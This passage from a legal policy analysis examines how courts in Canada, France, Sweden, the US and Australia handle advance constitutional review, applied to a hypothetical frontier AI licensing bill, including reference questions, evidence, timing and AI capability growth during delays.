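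The Council examined the safeguards in the text, not how well the software worked. It left that to Parliament, which would have to consider an evaluation of the experiment before making it permanent. The constitutional question could then come up again. The Council reviews only the final text of a bill, so the deputies' argument about a clause in an earlier version failed. It also does not check laws against treaties or EU law when it reviews them before promulgation, so their argument that the law's general rules on video surveillance ignored EU standards on AI, then still in draft, failed too. For the same reason, a French government worried about a conflict between its AI bill and EU law could not get an answer from the Council.

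The experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but in April 2025 the Council rejected the extension because it had no link to the original bill, according to a filing about a different law by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025). The end date later became 31 December 2027. In amendments published by the Assemblée nationale, the government has since proposed 2030, and Green deputies have objected that no evaluation has convincingly shown the software to be effective. Any further extension needs a new law, which deputies can again refer to the Council, now with evidence from actual use.

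Sweden's Council on Legislation, or Lagrådet, reviews draft laws and consists of serving and former justices. The panel for a 2026 bill on returning migrants, for example, had one serving justice and two former ones, according to Lagrådet's *Stärkt återvändandeverksamhet* (2026). On 27 November 2025 the government sent the Council a draft law to let police use real-time facial recognition in public places. The government proposed it to give police better tools against gang shootings and bombings, according to Regeringen's *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025). The EU's AI Act generally prohibits police from using this technology in public but lets member states legislate for limited exceptions.

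Two opposition parties cited the Council's opinion when the bill reached parliament. According to the Centre Party's *Motion till riksdagen 2025/26:3956* (Liljeberg), the Council thought the draft went considerably further than necessary to fight serious violent crime and therefore intruded too far on privacy. According to the Green Party's *Motion till riksdagen 2025/26:3953* (Westerlund), the Council also found the conditions for use broad enough to affect a large and indefinite number of people, and recalled that exceptions to the EU prohibition should be read narrowly. Both parties opposed the bill as drafted, so they had reason to choose the most critical passages. The Centre Party wanted parliament to reject the bill, while the Greens wanted a court to approve every use and the law to expire, perhaps after five years.

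On 21 May 2026, the Riksdag's justice committee supported the bill to let police use AI for real-time facial recognition. The majority reasoned that the bill stayed within the limits of the AI Act and that the threat from organised crime could justify a greater intrusion on privacy (Justitieutskottet, *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*). Under the law, police may search for a particular person only when this is absolutely necessary, for example to find a kidnapping victim or someone suspected of a listed serious crime. They need a permit from a prosecutor or court, but in urgent cases they can begin first and apply within 24 hours. The official text was published on 2 June (Svensk författningssamling, *SFS 2026:806*, 2026), and the law took effect on 1 July (Riksdag, *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*). Police in Malmö were due to have the system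 in use that autumn (Gräsberg, *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, 2026).

In an earlier European example, the European Parliament asked the EU Court of Justice for an opinion on a planned agreement to share airline passenger data with Canadian authorities, who would run automated checks on it. In 2017 the Court ruled that the EU could not conclude the agreement as it stood. Among other things, the Court required that the criteria for the automated checks be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and that a human review any match before officials acted against a passenger.

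The French, Swedish and EU measures all governed how public officials may use AI, and the main legal issue was privacy. Licensing private developers would raise questions about legislative power and free expression, so these rulings offer more guidance on safeguards than on whether the example bill would survive.

### Why US federal courts and Australia's High Court refuse

In July 1793 President George Washington's government was trying to stay out of the war between Britain and France, and it sent the Supreme Court justices twenty-nine questions about what its treaties required. They declined to answer, saying that the constitution separated the branches of government and that they were judges of a court of last resort. They also cited the clause that lets the president demand written opinions from the heads of executive departments, which they read as excluding judges. Law & Liberty finds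 this last argument weak, since a power to require advice from cabinet members does not obviously prevent a president from asking others for it.

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to actual cases and controversies. In 1787 the framers received a proposal to let the president and Congress ask the Supreme Court for opinions, but they never adopted it. Its wording was nearly the same as that of the Massachusetts constitution.

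In the early twentieth century Congress tried to get around the limit on advisory opinions by authorising certain Cherokee citizens to sue the United States to find out whether earlier laws on their land were valid. It also agreed to pay their lawyers if they won. In *Muskrat v. United States* (1911) the Supreme Court dismissed the suits because the government had no real interest opposed to theirs. Congress therefore could not order a test case on an AI licensing law, as Canada's Parliament did with the McCarthy Act.

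US federal courts refuse to give advisory opinions, but Johnson (2025), in *May Federal Courts Answer Questions When Not Deciding Cases?*, argues that the Constitution lets them answer a legal question without deciding a case if the answer helps another federal court with a pending case and the judges keep to the question asked. English and early American judges did this for centuries. Even on this view, a government with a draft AI bill could not get an opinion, because there would be no pending case.

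In 1910, Australia's Parliament allowed the government to ask the High Court whether a federal Act was valid, and made the Court's answer final. When the government asked about a shipping law, the Court struck down the provision allowing such questions. The majority in *In re Judiciary and Navigation Acts* (1921) held that the constitution let Parliament give the Court jurisdiction only over "matters", and that a matter had to involve some immediate right, duty or liability. One judge, Henry Higgins, dissented.

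Australia and Canada reached different results partly because their statutes were drafted differently. In 1912 the Privy Council accepted Canada's procedure as an advisory task that Parliament could add to a court's ordinary work. Australia's statute made the court's answer conclusive, so the judges saw giving it as an exercise of judicial power, which the Australian constitution restricts much more strictly. Removing that limit would take a referendum. However, an Australian state that objected to a federal AI licensing law could sue as soon as the law was enacted, without waiting for the regulator to refuse anyone a licence.

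### The objection that judges have prejudged later cases

In the early seventeenth century, the English judge Sir Edward Coke objected to the Crown's habit of privately consulting judges about prosecutions they might later try. He asked how judges could be impartial when they had given their opinions "without hearing of the party", and when a small change in the facts might alter the case. Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument in *The Federalist* against giving judges a share in the presidential veto.

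Felix Frankfurter, then a Harvard law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, argued against advisory opinions in 1930. He thought that a law's constitutionality often depends on facts, and that some of the facts justifying it emerge only after it takes effect. Judges who answer early therefore work in what he called an "unreal atmosphere", without litigants who have something to lose. Having committed themselves on thin evidence, they will find it hard to change their minds, even if no rule binds them to the earlier opinion.

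Suppose the Supreme Court of Canada advises that licensing under the example bill is a justified limit on expression because audits alone would not protect the public. Two years later, the regulator refuses a developer a licence, and the developer brings evidence that audits work well. It must then persuade judges who have already advised the government otherwise, in a proceeding where the developer may not have been a party.

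Coke's complaint about unheard parties is much weaker in Canada, because a developer that expected to need a licence could apply to take part. But a company founded after the opinion, or one that had not foreseen how the regulator would act, would have missed the chance.

Defenders of advisory opinions answer Frankfurter that the opinions are not precedents. In every US state that uses them except Colorado, the justices issue them in their own names, not the court's, which according to Law & Liberty suggests that later courts are free to disagree. This answer is weaker in Canada, where everyone treats the opinions as though they were binding, according to *Courts without Cases* (Mathen, 2018).

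The Supreme Court of Canada has nevertheless reversed one of its advisory opinions. In 1990, on a reference from Manitoba, it upheld criminal laws against brothels and against soliciting in public. In *Canada v. Bedford* (2013), it unanimously struck down both, along with a third offence, after three current and former sex workers brought extensive evidence that the laws made their work more dangerous. The Court held that a trial judge could revisit a settled question if the case raised new legal issues, or if a change in circumstances or evidence had fundamentally shifted the debate. An advisory opinion therefore need not be final, but this reversal took twenty-three years, and by then none of the judges who had written the 1990 opinion was still on the Court.

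A country can also separate the people who advise on a law from the people who later judge it. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Luxembourg because four of the five judges who heard a dairy association's case had earlier advised on the regulation in dispute. In 2003 it accepted a similar arrangement in the Netherlands, where the Council of State both advises on bills and hears appeals against government decisions. The court found that the Council's advice and the later case over a railway route did not concern the same question. The Dutch have since divided the Council's advisory and judicial work between two divisions. Separation makes the advice a less reliable forecast of what the judges will decide, and a government that asks whether its AI licence would survive in court mainly wants that forecast.

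Nobody seems to know how strong the psychological effect is. A Law & Liberty writer knew of no study comparing advisory opinions with the outcomes of later lawsuits over the same laws. Until there is one, the objection should count most on questions where new evidence is likely, such as whether a milder rule would work as well. It matters less for the division of powers over AI, where evidence from a company in a later lawsuit would rarely change the answer.

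### The nearest US substitutes

Congress cannot ask a court for an opinion on a bill, but it can write a law so that a court is likely to rule before the law has much effect. The main tool is the pre-enforcement challenge, a lawsuit against an enacted law brought before officials apply it to the plaintiff. The plaintiff must show that it intends to do something the law forbids and faces a credible threat of enforcement. A developer that planned to release a model above the threshold in the MONITOR Act could probably show both.

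A delayed start date, like those in the Illinois law and the SAFE AI Act, gives such a lawsuit time to finish. Congress can also direct every challenge to one court. It did both in the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban. The law sent all challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington and gave the company 270 days to sell. The appeals court upheld the law, and the Supreme Court did too on January 17, 2025, two days before the ban was due to start.

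The justices in the TikTok case were uneasy about deciding it so quickly. They stressed that their ruling was narrow and, because the technology was so new, repeated Justice Frankfurter's 1944 warning to take care not to "embarrass the future". A fast-track case on frontier AI would put judges in much the same position as a Canadian reference does, with little evidence of how the law works in practice.

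An early lawsuit can also fail for lack of detail. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws on how social media platforms moderate content. Trade associations had challenged the laws before they took effect. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had focused on the main feeds of the biggest platforms and had not worked out what else the laws covered. A challenge to an entire AI statute could have the same problem if the statute covered model weights, chatbots and internal research tools.

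Someone with a real stake must also choose to sue. When Congress gave the president a line-item veto in 1996, it authorised its own members to challenge the law and provided a quick appeal to the Supreme Court. Six members sued, and the Court dismissed the case in 1997 because the law had not injured them personally. It struck down the veto a year later, after President Bill Clinton had used it and people who lost money had sued. AI companies may prefer not to sue because compliance is cheap or because a public fight against a safety law would look bad. The law's validity would then remain in doubt, and the government would have no way to force a ruling.

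Drafters can limit the damage from a late court defeat by using a severability clause to instruct courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. Judges usually comply if the remaining parts can work alone. Congress went further in its 1985 deficit-reduction law, which gave the Comptroller General a role in deciding automatic spending cuts. Lawmakers knew this was constitutionally doubtful, so they provided for an expedited lawsuit and wrote a fallback procedure in which Congress would vote on the cuts. When the Supreme Court found the Comptroller General's role unconstitutional in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the fallback took effect.

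A federal AI bill could follow the same plan. Its main provisions would require developers to get a licence before release. If a court struck down that requirement, the fallback would require the same developers to undergo audits and report incidents. Congress would have to agree on both versions in advance, without the reasons a reference opinion would have given it for preferring one.

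## Writing the questions and building the factual record

When a Canadian cabinet refers a bill to the courts, it writes the questions and files most of the evidence. By asking careful questions about an AI licence, it could learn which clauses to keep or drop. If its questions are vague or it files too little evidence, the court might heavily qualify its answer or give none.

### Wording the questions

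Governments usually attach the draft law to their order and ask whether it is within the legislature's authority, and then, "If not, in what particular or particulars, and to what extent?" The second question lets the judges reject one clause and approve the rest. The draft marriage law that the federal government referred in 2003 had one section opening civil marriage to same-sex couples and another confirming that religious officials could refuse to perform marriages against their beliefs. In *Reference re Same-Sex Marriage* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the first section but found the second outside Parliament's authority, because only the provinces can legislate on who performs marriages. Federal lawyers had defended the second section as only a reassurance. Drafters of an AI bill might want to add similar reassurances, such as a promise that hospitals may keep using unlicensed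 models, and these could fail for the same reason.

According to the Supreme Court of Canada, a reference on Quebec's sales tax concerned "provisions similar to those" in an attached schedule. The word "similar" gives a legislature some room to amend its draft and still rely on the opinion. Since a parliamentary committee would probably amend an AI bill, the cabinet could use the same phrase in its reference questions, though the opinion would be less useful the more the final law differed from the draft.

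Judges sometimes clarify a vague question themselves. The third marriage question was whether freedom of religion protects religious officials from "being compelled" to perform same-sex marriages, and it did not specify who might compel them. The Court took it to mean compulsion by the state, because this Charter right does not bind private people.

### When judges decline to answer

Puddister (2019), in *A Question They Can't Refuse*, collected all 97 references that the provincial courts of appeal and the Supreme Court decided from 1949 to 2017 and recorded which questions the judges answered. The judges answered every question in 79 cases (81.4%) and declined at least one in 17, with data missing for one case. The average reference contained 3.33 questions, of which the judges answered 2.84.

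Puddister sorted the refusals by the reasons the judges gave. In eleven cases they thought an answer was unnecessary, in six they had too little information, and in two they thought the question was inappropriate for a court. These add up to more than 17 because judges in two cases gave different reasons for different questions. She did not judge the quality of the answers, so one too vague to help a government still counts as an answer. The number of refusals therefore understates how often governments get no usable advice.

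Governments tend to begin by asking whether a whole statute is valid, and judges tend to take the questions in order. If they find the statute invalid, they may decline to answer later questions about particular sections as unnecessary. In 1985, Saskatchewan's appeal court found that a provincial abortion law was outside the province's powers and declined a further question about it as "purely academic". Most such refusals look harmless, but a cabinet that wanted to redraft an AI bill after losing would need the court's views on those sections. It should therefore word the later questions so that the court can answer them even if it finds the whole bill invalid.

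The refusals for lack of information matter more to an AI bill. In the early 1990s Alberta referred the federal goods and services tax to its own court, which found the tax unconstitutional in several respects. The Supreme Court upheld the tax on appeal, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Goods and Services Tax Reference*. The Court declined to answer Alberta's four-part question about how the tax would apply to unspecified provincial bodies in hypothetical situations, saying that nobody could answer it "with any assurance of correctness", but it decided the rest of the case.

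Prince Edward Island's cabinet asked 21 questions about the province's liability for the abuse of children in an orphanage that it had helped to fund. It supplied only a short statement of facts and a collection of statutes. In 2010 the Supreme Court complained, as the provincial court had, that such a thin record put the usefulness of the exercise in doubt. Puddister discusses the case as a refusal but leaves it out of her table, which suggests that a refusal is hard to distinguish from an answer too cautious to use.

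New Brunswick asked three questions about a plan for a single criminal court without providing a draft bill or explaining the plan. In 1983 the Supreme Court called this "extremely flimsy material" but answered anyway, because it could make out the plan's essential features. Section 53 would let the federal cabinet ask about AI licensing before drafting anything, but the cabinet would be relying on the Court to answer despite similarly thin material.

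The Court gave reasons other than missing facts for its best-known refusal. Six months after asking its first three questions about same-sex marriage, the federal government added a fourth, on whether the existing opposite-sex requirement was consistent with the Charter. The Court declined to answer it for three reasons. The government had said it would legislate for same-sex marriage whatever the answer. Thousands of couples had already married in reliance on lower-court rulings that the government had chosen not to appeal. And an opinion upholding the old rule would have made the law confusing, because those rulings would still have bound the provinces where judges had made them. A minister who promised to enact an AI licensing requirement regardless of the Court's opinion would invite the first objection.

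The Court also said that judges must decide whether to answer without presuming what the answer would be. So a cabinet cannot treat a refusal as a sign that its bill is legally flawed.

According to Puddister, the legal scholars Grant Huscroft and John McEvoy argue that section 53 gives the Court no discretion to refuse a question, and on a strict reading a cabinet could send the same question back. Alberta does not seem to have tried this after the tax case. Mathen notes that the Court has never explained where its discretion comes from. Puddister defends that discretion as a way for judges to protect their independence, and suggests that courts should normally insist on a draft bill. Ottawa could easily provide one.

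### What the asking government controls

A government can influence who seems to have won by choosing what to ask. In 1981 Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau planned to have the constitution amended over the objections of several provinces. Manitoba, Newfoundland and Quebec referred the plan to their own courts, and the cases went on to the Supreme Court. The provinces asked whether the law required their consent, and also whether constitutional convention did. Conventions are rules of political practice that courts do not normally enforce. The Court held that convention required provincial consent but the law did not. Ottawa would probably have asked only about the law and won outright. Likewise, a province that disliked the example bill could ask about schools and hospitals, where federal licensing looks most intrusive, while Ottawa would ask about weapons.

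The government that asks the questions also assembles the evidence. In 2017 Nova Scotia's cabinet asked its appeal court whether a law that limited public-sector pay violated the Charter and, if so, whether the violation was justified. It filed 9,921 pages of budgets, bond ratings, bargaining documents and press reports. Eight unions that had joined the case asked to add affidavits from ten union officials and three independent experts. The government objected, and the court refused the unions' request because a long dispute over evidence would defeat the purpose of a quick opinion.

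The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal declined to answer either question put to it in *Reference re Bill 148, An Act Respecting the Sustainability of Public Services* (2022). It reasoned that whether the law violated freedom of association depended partly on how the government had dealt with the unions. The court could not decide that from documents that no witness had vouched for and that the unions had no chance to contradict. By then the government had also exempted every group of employees the law covered, so an answer would have had little practical use. The case, which came after the period Puddister studied, is the clearest warning for Ottawa. If the federal government filed its own tests of AI models and then opposed evidence from developers, it could produce a very large record and still get no answer.

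Interveners, meaning outside groups that the court allows to take part, can correct some of this imbalance. More than twenty took part in the marriage reference. But the court decides how much they may do. In the tax reference, the Supreme Court of Canada let one intervener address a single question for no more than twenty minutes, though the intervener could also file a report it had prepared.

Counsel appointed by the court can do more, because they may file evidence as well as argument. Under the rules published by Justice Canada, they have eight weeks from their appointment or from the government's filing, whichever is later. That is very little time to find experts who can respond to a technical file on AI. However, if the Court appointed opposing counsel at the outset, they could also prepare during the government's twelve weeks, which would give them about twenty in all.

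### The polygamy reference as a model

British Columbia's cabinet can send a question to the province's trial court instead of its appeal court. In October 2009, it asked the trial court whether Canada's criminal ban on polygamy was consistent with the Charter and what prosecutors had to prove to get a conviction. Mathen explains that the government wanted to file affidavits and examine witnesses, which would have been difficult in an appeal court.

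The federal and provincial governments both defended the polygamy ban, so the court appointed an amicus to argue against it, as ABlawg (2012) describes. The amicus had three lawyers, and the two governments had eleven. Some of the eleven other participants helped the amicus, including civil liberties groups, a polyamory association and James Oler, a leader of the polygamous community of Bountiful whom prosecutors had earlier charged. Others supported the ban.

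The hearing took 42 days between November 2010 and April 2011. JURIST's *Polygamy in Canada* (2011) reports that much of the evidence was in writing, that lawyers cross-examined a few of the experts, and that present and former members of the Bountiful community testified anonymously, some by video. Chief Justice Robert Bauman also had a review of the research literature and a statistical analysis, and heard evidence on whether polygamy was likely to spread in Canada.

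The Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Reference re Section 293 of the Criminal Code of Canada* (2011) has more than 1,300 paragraphs, over eighty of them on what evidence to admit and how to treat it. The province conceded at the start that Canada's polygamy ban could not survive without evidence of harm. Chief Justice Bauman found "a very strong basis for a reasoned apprehension of harm" to women, children and society, and largely upheld the ban. The opinion was not binding, but Craig Jones, who argued the province's case, said in CityNews' *BC Supreme Court upholds Canada's ban on polygamy* (2011) that a later court would disregard the record "at its peril". Jones had just won, but his point is fair, because a later challenger would have to answer the evidence as well as the opinion.

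The second question, about what prosecutors had to prove, let participants argue for a position between upholding the ban and striking it down. West Coast LEAF's *Polygamy Reference [2010]* describes the group's argument that the offence should cover only exploitative or abusive relationships. Bauman rejected that argument and read the offence broadly. Ottawa would have little use for such a question while it could still rewrite its AI bill, but a province that referred an enacted AI law could ask one.

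An AI bill could not match this record in every respect. The polygamy ban dated from 1890, and witnesses could describe life in a community where police had investigated polygamy. For the example bill, experts could testify about AI models, but no witness could describe the effects of a licensing requirement that had never been in force.

The federal cabinet cannot choose a trial court, because section 53 sends its references straight to the Supreme Court. It could still reproduce part of the trial process in writing. The Court's rules require it to ask a judge to schedule the reference and settle any procedural issues. Government lawyers could use that motion to propose that opponents cross-examine the federal experts before the hearing and file the transcripts. They could also agree in advance not to oppose evidence of reasonable length from developers, provinces and civil liberties groups.

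### Questions for the example bill

Suppose the example bill lets the cabinet change the capability threshold by regulation, and the cabinet attaches the bill to its order. The order could ask:

1. Does Parliament have the power to enact the attached bill? If not, which provisions exceed that power, and how far?
2. Whatever the answer to question 1, would the licence requirement limit freedom of expression under section 2(b) of the Charter if it applied to (a) model weights, (b) source code or (c) research papers?
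3. If so, would the limit be justified under section 1 of the Charter?
4. May Parliament let the cabinet change the capability threshold by regulation, as the attached bill provides?
5. Could the regulator, consistently with the Charter, refuse a licence for a model that had passed independent safety tests?

Question 2 begins with "whatever the answer to question 1" so that the judges have a reason to answer it even if the bill fails on jurisdiction. The Charter also binds the provinces, so a province that wanted to enact the licence itself would need the same answer.

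| Subject | Evidence to file | Probable response |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's authority | Capability evaluations, incident reports, studies of how published weights spread, evidence on what provinces could do alone | Answer |
| Freedom of expression | Expert evidence on what weights, code and papers communicate, and to whom | Answer, perhaps qualified for weights |
| Justification of the limit | Results of audits and disclosure rules elsewhere, confidential developer data, costs of licensing | Partial answer, or refusal if the evidence is thin or one-sided |
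| Changing the threshold | The bill itself, plus examples of thresholds that became outdated | Answer |
| Refusal of a tested model | A real application and the regulator's reasons, which do not exist yet | Refusal |

The last question resembles Alberta's hypothetical about unspecified provincial bodies. "Independent safety tests" could mean many things, and the answer would depend on what the tests covered and what else the regulator knew. The cabinet would do better to leave the question out, or to ask whether the bill's licensing criteria and appeal process are fair on their face.

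A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a particular thing, such as help an untrained person plan a biological attack. The results could help show that the danger is serious enough to concern the whole country. But they are only indirect evidence of harm outside the laboratory, so an expert would have to explain the connection, and opponents would need a chance to question that expert. Incident reports describe real events, but mostly minor ones if the rule is meant to prevent a disaster that has not yet occurred. Some reports may already exist under California's law, but the state would have to be willing to share them.

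Developers have most of the best evidence on whether milder rules would work. They know which dangerous abilities their own tests missed and what outside auditors later found. A reference, unlike an ordinary lawsuit, has no compulsory disclosure, so Ottawa could not use it to make them hand this over. Developers that volunteered evidence would choose what helped them. The government could collect data under other powers before the reference started, or ask Parliament to enact a reporting duty first and refer the licensing provisions later.

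Secrecy is another difficulty. The polygamy court hid witnesses' names to protect them, but everyone could still hear and challenge their testimony. An AI company would want to hide the content of its evidence, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards. The Supreme Court's rules already provide for redacted electronic copies of written arguments that contain protected information. But if only the government and the judges saw the originals, the Court would have the same one-sided record that troubled the judges in Nova Scotia. It could instead let appointed counsel and their experts see the data under a confidentiality order, while the public received a summary.

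### Evidence about a fast-moving technology

AI models change within months, so evidence filed at the start of a reference may be out of date by the hearing, and more so by the time Parliament votes. This is a serious argument for having courts judge AI rules only in real disputes, on current facts.

Changes in the facts matter most when they would change the Court's answer. To decide whether Parliament has authority, the Court would rely mostly on facts that change slowly, such as how easily published weights spread between provinces. A better model next year would not change that, and a more dangerous one would strengthen the federal case. The government's experts should still openly state which discoveries would overturn their conclusions.

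The legal standard also helps, because the governments in the polygamy reference had to show a reasoned apprehension of harm but did not have to predict precisely how much harm there would be. In another reference, the Supreme Court upheld the federal ban on forced genetic testing, a law about a developing science. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *The Genetic Non-Discrimination Act Reference* (2021) explains that the law makes it illegal to require a genetic test as a condition of a contract or service. The issue was whether Parliament could prohibit that requirement, and better tests would not have changed the issue much. But the judges were closely divided, so general evidence did not make the case easy.

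Drafters can also leave facts that are likely to change out of the question. If the cabinet asked whether a particular number of computing operations was a suitable threshold, the opinion might be obsolete within a year. The fourth draft question is about who may change the threshold and how, so the answer would still hold after the number changed.

The objection applies most strongly to the question on justification. Whether audits would protect the public as well as a licence depends on how good auditors are at finding dangerous abilities, which could quickly improve or worsen. In the marriage reference, the Court refused to judge possible conflicts between same-sex marriage and religious freedom in a "factual vacuum", because Parliament had not yet passed the law. It still found the draft consistent with the Charter, because no one had shown that the law would create conflicts that courts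 could not resolve. The Court might similarly find that an AI licence could be justified in principle and leave whether it is necessary to a later case.

The cabinet could ask to file updated evidence shortly before the hearing, as long as opponents had time to respond. It could also state its assumptions in the question, for example that no existing audit method reliably detects a certain dangerous ability, so that readers would know when the opinion no longer applied. But a question with too many assumptions would look like Alberta's, and the Court might decline to answer it. If the government could not assemble good evidence from both sides, it could drop the justification question, get an answer on Parliament's authority, and defend the licence in an ordinary trial after the regulator had made some decisions. Developers would then have to comply for a time without knowing whether the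 licence was a justified limit on their rights.

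## When to ask, and what waiting costs

A cabinet that refers a law to the courts chooses the questions and when to ask them. It can ask about a draft, a bill before the legislature, an Act that has passed but not taken effect, or a law in force. A law is easier to change early on, but judges have better evidence later, and the public may have some protection while they deliberate. At any stage, the Supreme Court of Canada usually needs more than a year to answer a large constitutional reference, and AI models change a great deal in that time.

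### Four moments to ask

Canada's federal cabinet asked the Supreme Court about draft legislation in the marriage reference of 2003 and the securities reference of 2010. At that stage no regulator has hired staff and no company has paid for compliance, so a negative answer wastes little except time. But the country goes without the law while it waits. Investors lost little during the securities reference because provincial regulators continued their work. Canada has no frontier AI law, so during a reference on one, developers could release whatever the general law allowed.

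Once a bill is before Parliament, judges have a text that ministers have defended in public, and the government can file evidence from committee hearings. But committees amend bills, and bills lapse when a session ends. The cabinet handled this sensibly in its 2013 reference on Senate reform. Its questions, which the Supreme Court of Canada reproduces in its docket, cited clauses of Bill C-7, then before Parliament, and of two older bills that had lapsed. The cabinet also asked about alternatives, such as fixed terms for senators of nine years, ten or more, eight or less, or the life of two or three Parliaments. Bill C-7 lapsed two months before the hearing, and the Court answered anyway. An AI reference could likewise ask about a federal licence, a licence that gives way to equivalent provincial ones, and an audit scheme with no licence, so that if the first option failed, the cabinet would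 already have the Court's opinion on the others.

An Act's text is final once it has passed, but nobody has to obey it until it takes effect. Canadian statutes often let the cabinet fix the starting date, so ministers could bring reporting duties into force at once and delay the licence, much as Parliament delayed two sections of its 1941 war tax. But if the court's answer is negative, ministers must return to Parliament for an amendment. Developers must also decide whether to hire people and build tests for a licence that may never exist.

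Alberta's first reference on the federal Impact Assessment Act, which governs reviews of projects such as mines and pipelines, shows what happens when a government asks about a law already in force. The province's appeal court found the Act unconstitutional in May 2022. The law firm Blakes told clients that the opinion was advisory and did not change how the Act applied, so companies had to keep complying with a law that four of five judges had called invalid. For a safety law, the advantage is that protection continues while the courts deliberate. Judges would also have real licence applications to consider, which they lack at every earlier stage.

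Ministers would probably do best to start the reference on the day they table the example AI bill, let committees study it while lawyers prepare their arguments, and hold back only the licence if Parliament finishes before the court. There is a precedent for starting both at once. The finance minister tabled the securities bill in the House of Commons on 26 May 2010 and started the reference the same day, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Securities Regulation and the Division of Powers* (2011).

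### How long references have taken

| Reference | Law's status when the government asked | Date of request | Supreme Court hearing | Supreme Court opinion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | Draft | 16 July 2003 | 6–7 October 2004 | 9 December 2004 | Just under 17 months |
| Securities | Draft, tabled the same day | 26 May 2010 | 13–14 April 2011 | 22 December 2011 | Just under 19 months |
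| Senate reform | Bill before Parliament | 1 February 2013 | 12–14 November 2013 | 25 April 2014 | Just under 15 months |
| Greenhouse gas (Saskatchewan's request) | Bill before Parliament | April 2018 | 22–23 September 2020 | 25 March 2021 | 35 months |
| Impact assessment | In force | September 2019 | 21–22 March 2023 | 13 October 2023 | 49 months |
| Impact assessment, after amendment | In force | November 2024 | None | None; Alberta's court answered on 9 October 2026 | About 23 months |

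Federal references took between fifteen and nineteen months because they go straight to the Supreme Court under section 53. Provincial references that reached the Supreme Court took two or three times as long. Saskatchewan's appeal court answered the carbon tax question in May 2019, about a year after the province asked. The appeal took almost two more years, partly because the pandemic delayed the hearing from March to September 2020. Alberta's appeal court took 32 months to answer the impact assessment question, and the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Impact Assessment Act* (2023) followed 17 months later.

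Alberta then referred the amended Act in November 2024 (Government of Alberta, *Impact Assessment Act ruled unconstitutional*, 2026). The hearing began fifteen months later (paNOW, *Alberta challenge to federal project review law being heard in court, again*, 2026). The province won again in October 2026 (The Canadian Press, 2026), more than seven years after the original Act took effect.

Ottawa decided not to appeal and will amend the Act again, according to the Government of Alberta's *‘No new pipelines’ law defeated* (2026). An appeal as slow as the previous one would have ended around March 2028. Chalifour and Wright (2026), in *Environmental Federalism at a Crossroads*, call the decision a missed opportunity because the Supreme Court could have clarified how far federal power over the environment reaches. If one province's court ruled against a federal AI law, Ottawa would face the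 same choice between quickly rewriting the law to fit that court's view and appealing, which would leave the law in doubt for another year or more.

In the Canadian federal government's own references, preparation took most of the time. The judges gave their opinion two months after the marriage hearing, just over five months after the Senate hearing and eight months after the securities hearing. In the securities reference, the Supreme Court of Canada received the federal government's main argument and 33 volumes of evidence almost seven months after the reference began. In the Senate reference, it received the federal argument and 17 volumes after six months. A government that finished its argument and evidence before starting an AI reference could save much of that preparation time.

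A government could also shorten the wait by settling its questions before it refers them. The Supreme Court of Canada had planned to hear the same-sex marriage reference in mid-April 2004, but in January the government added a fourth question and the hearing moved to October. If the judges had heard the case in April and deliberated for the same two months, their opinion would have come about eleven months after the referral. The Court declined to answer the added question, which had delayed the opinion by half a year.

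The Court can go faster. In March 1976 the cabinet asked about wage and price controls that were already in force, and the Court answered in July. In October 2013 it asked whether a Federal Court judge could fill one of Quebec's seats on the Supreme Court, and the opinion came five months later. The 2013 question depended almost entirely on the wording and history of a statute. In an AI reference, the Court could decide equally fast whether the cabinet may change the capability threshold. It would need longer to decide whether audits would protect the public as well as a licence, because both sides would need experts.

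### Courts with a deadline

France's constitution gives the Constitutional Council one month to decide on a law, or eight days if the government declares the matter urgent. The Council used the whole month on the Olympic surveillance law, from 17 April to 17 May 2023. The Irish Supreme Court has sixty days from the date the president refers a bill. In both countries the law cannot take effect until the judges have ruled, so without a deadline a slow court could block it indefinitely. A Canadian reference doesn't stop Parliament from passing or applying a law, which may be why section 53 has no time limit.

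The French council could rule within a month partly because it judged only the text. A Canadian court could also judge much of the example bill on its text, but it would struggle to test expert evidence from both sides in sixty days. Judges can meet a longer fixed deadline, as two US courts did when they decided the TikTok case within nine months of the law's enactment.

### What a wait means for AI

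METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, often 50%. The tasks are mostly in software. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

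Seventeen months separated the Alberta and Supreme Court opinions on impact assessment. At the current pace that is:

17 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 4.7 doublings, and 2^4.7 ≈ 26

Over a wait that long, models would go from tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours to tasks that take about 700 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work. Even the Senate reference, the quickest of Ottawa's three in the table, was long enough for a seventeenfold increase in task length. Ireland's sixty-day limit would allow an increase of about half, and France's one-month limit about a fifth.

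These figures measure capability, not danger. A model that can finish software tasks 26 times longer is not 26 times more likely to help someone build a weapon. The likelihood depends on what the model knows about biology or chemistry, what safeguards its developer has added and who can use it. Models might gain some dangerous abilities suddenly while the time horizon grows smoothly, and they might never gain others.

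The figure of 26 is also rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to include uncertainty in human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 10% change in the doubling time would lower 26 to about 20 or raise it to about 38.

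Equal multiples of task length may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's models are well past that range, but nobody knows how difficulty will vary with length for tasks that last months.

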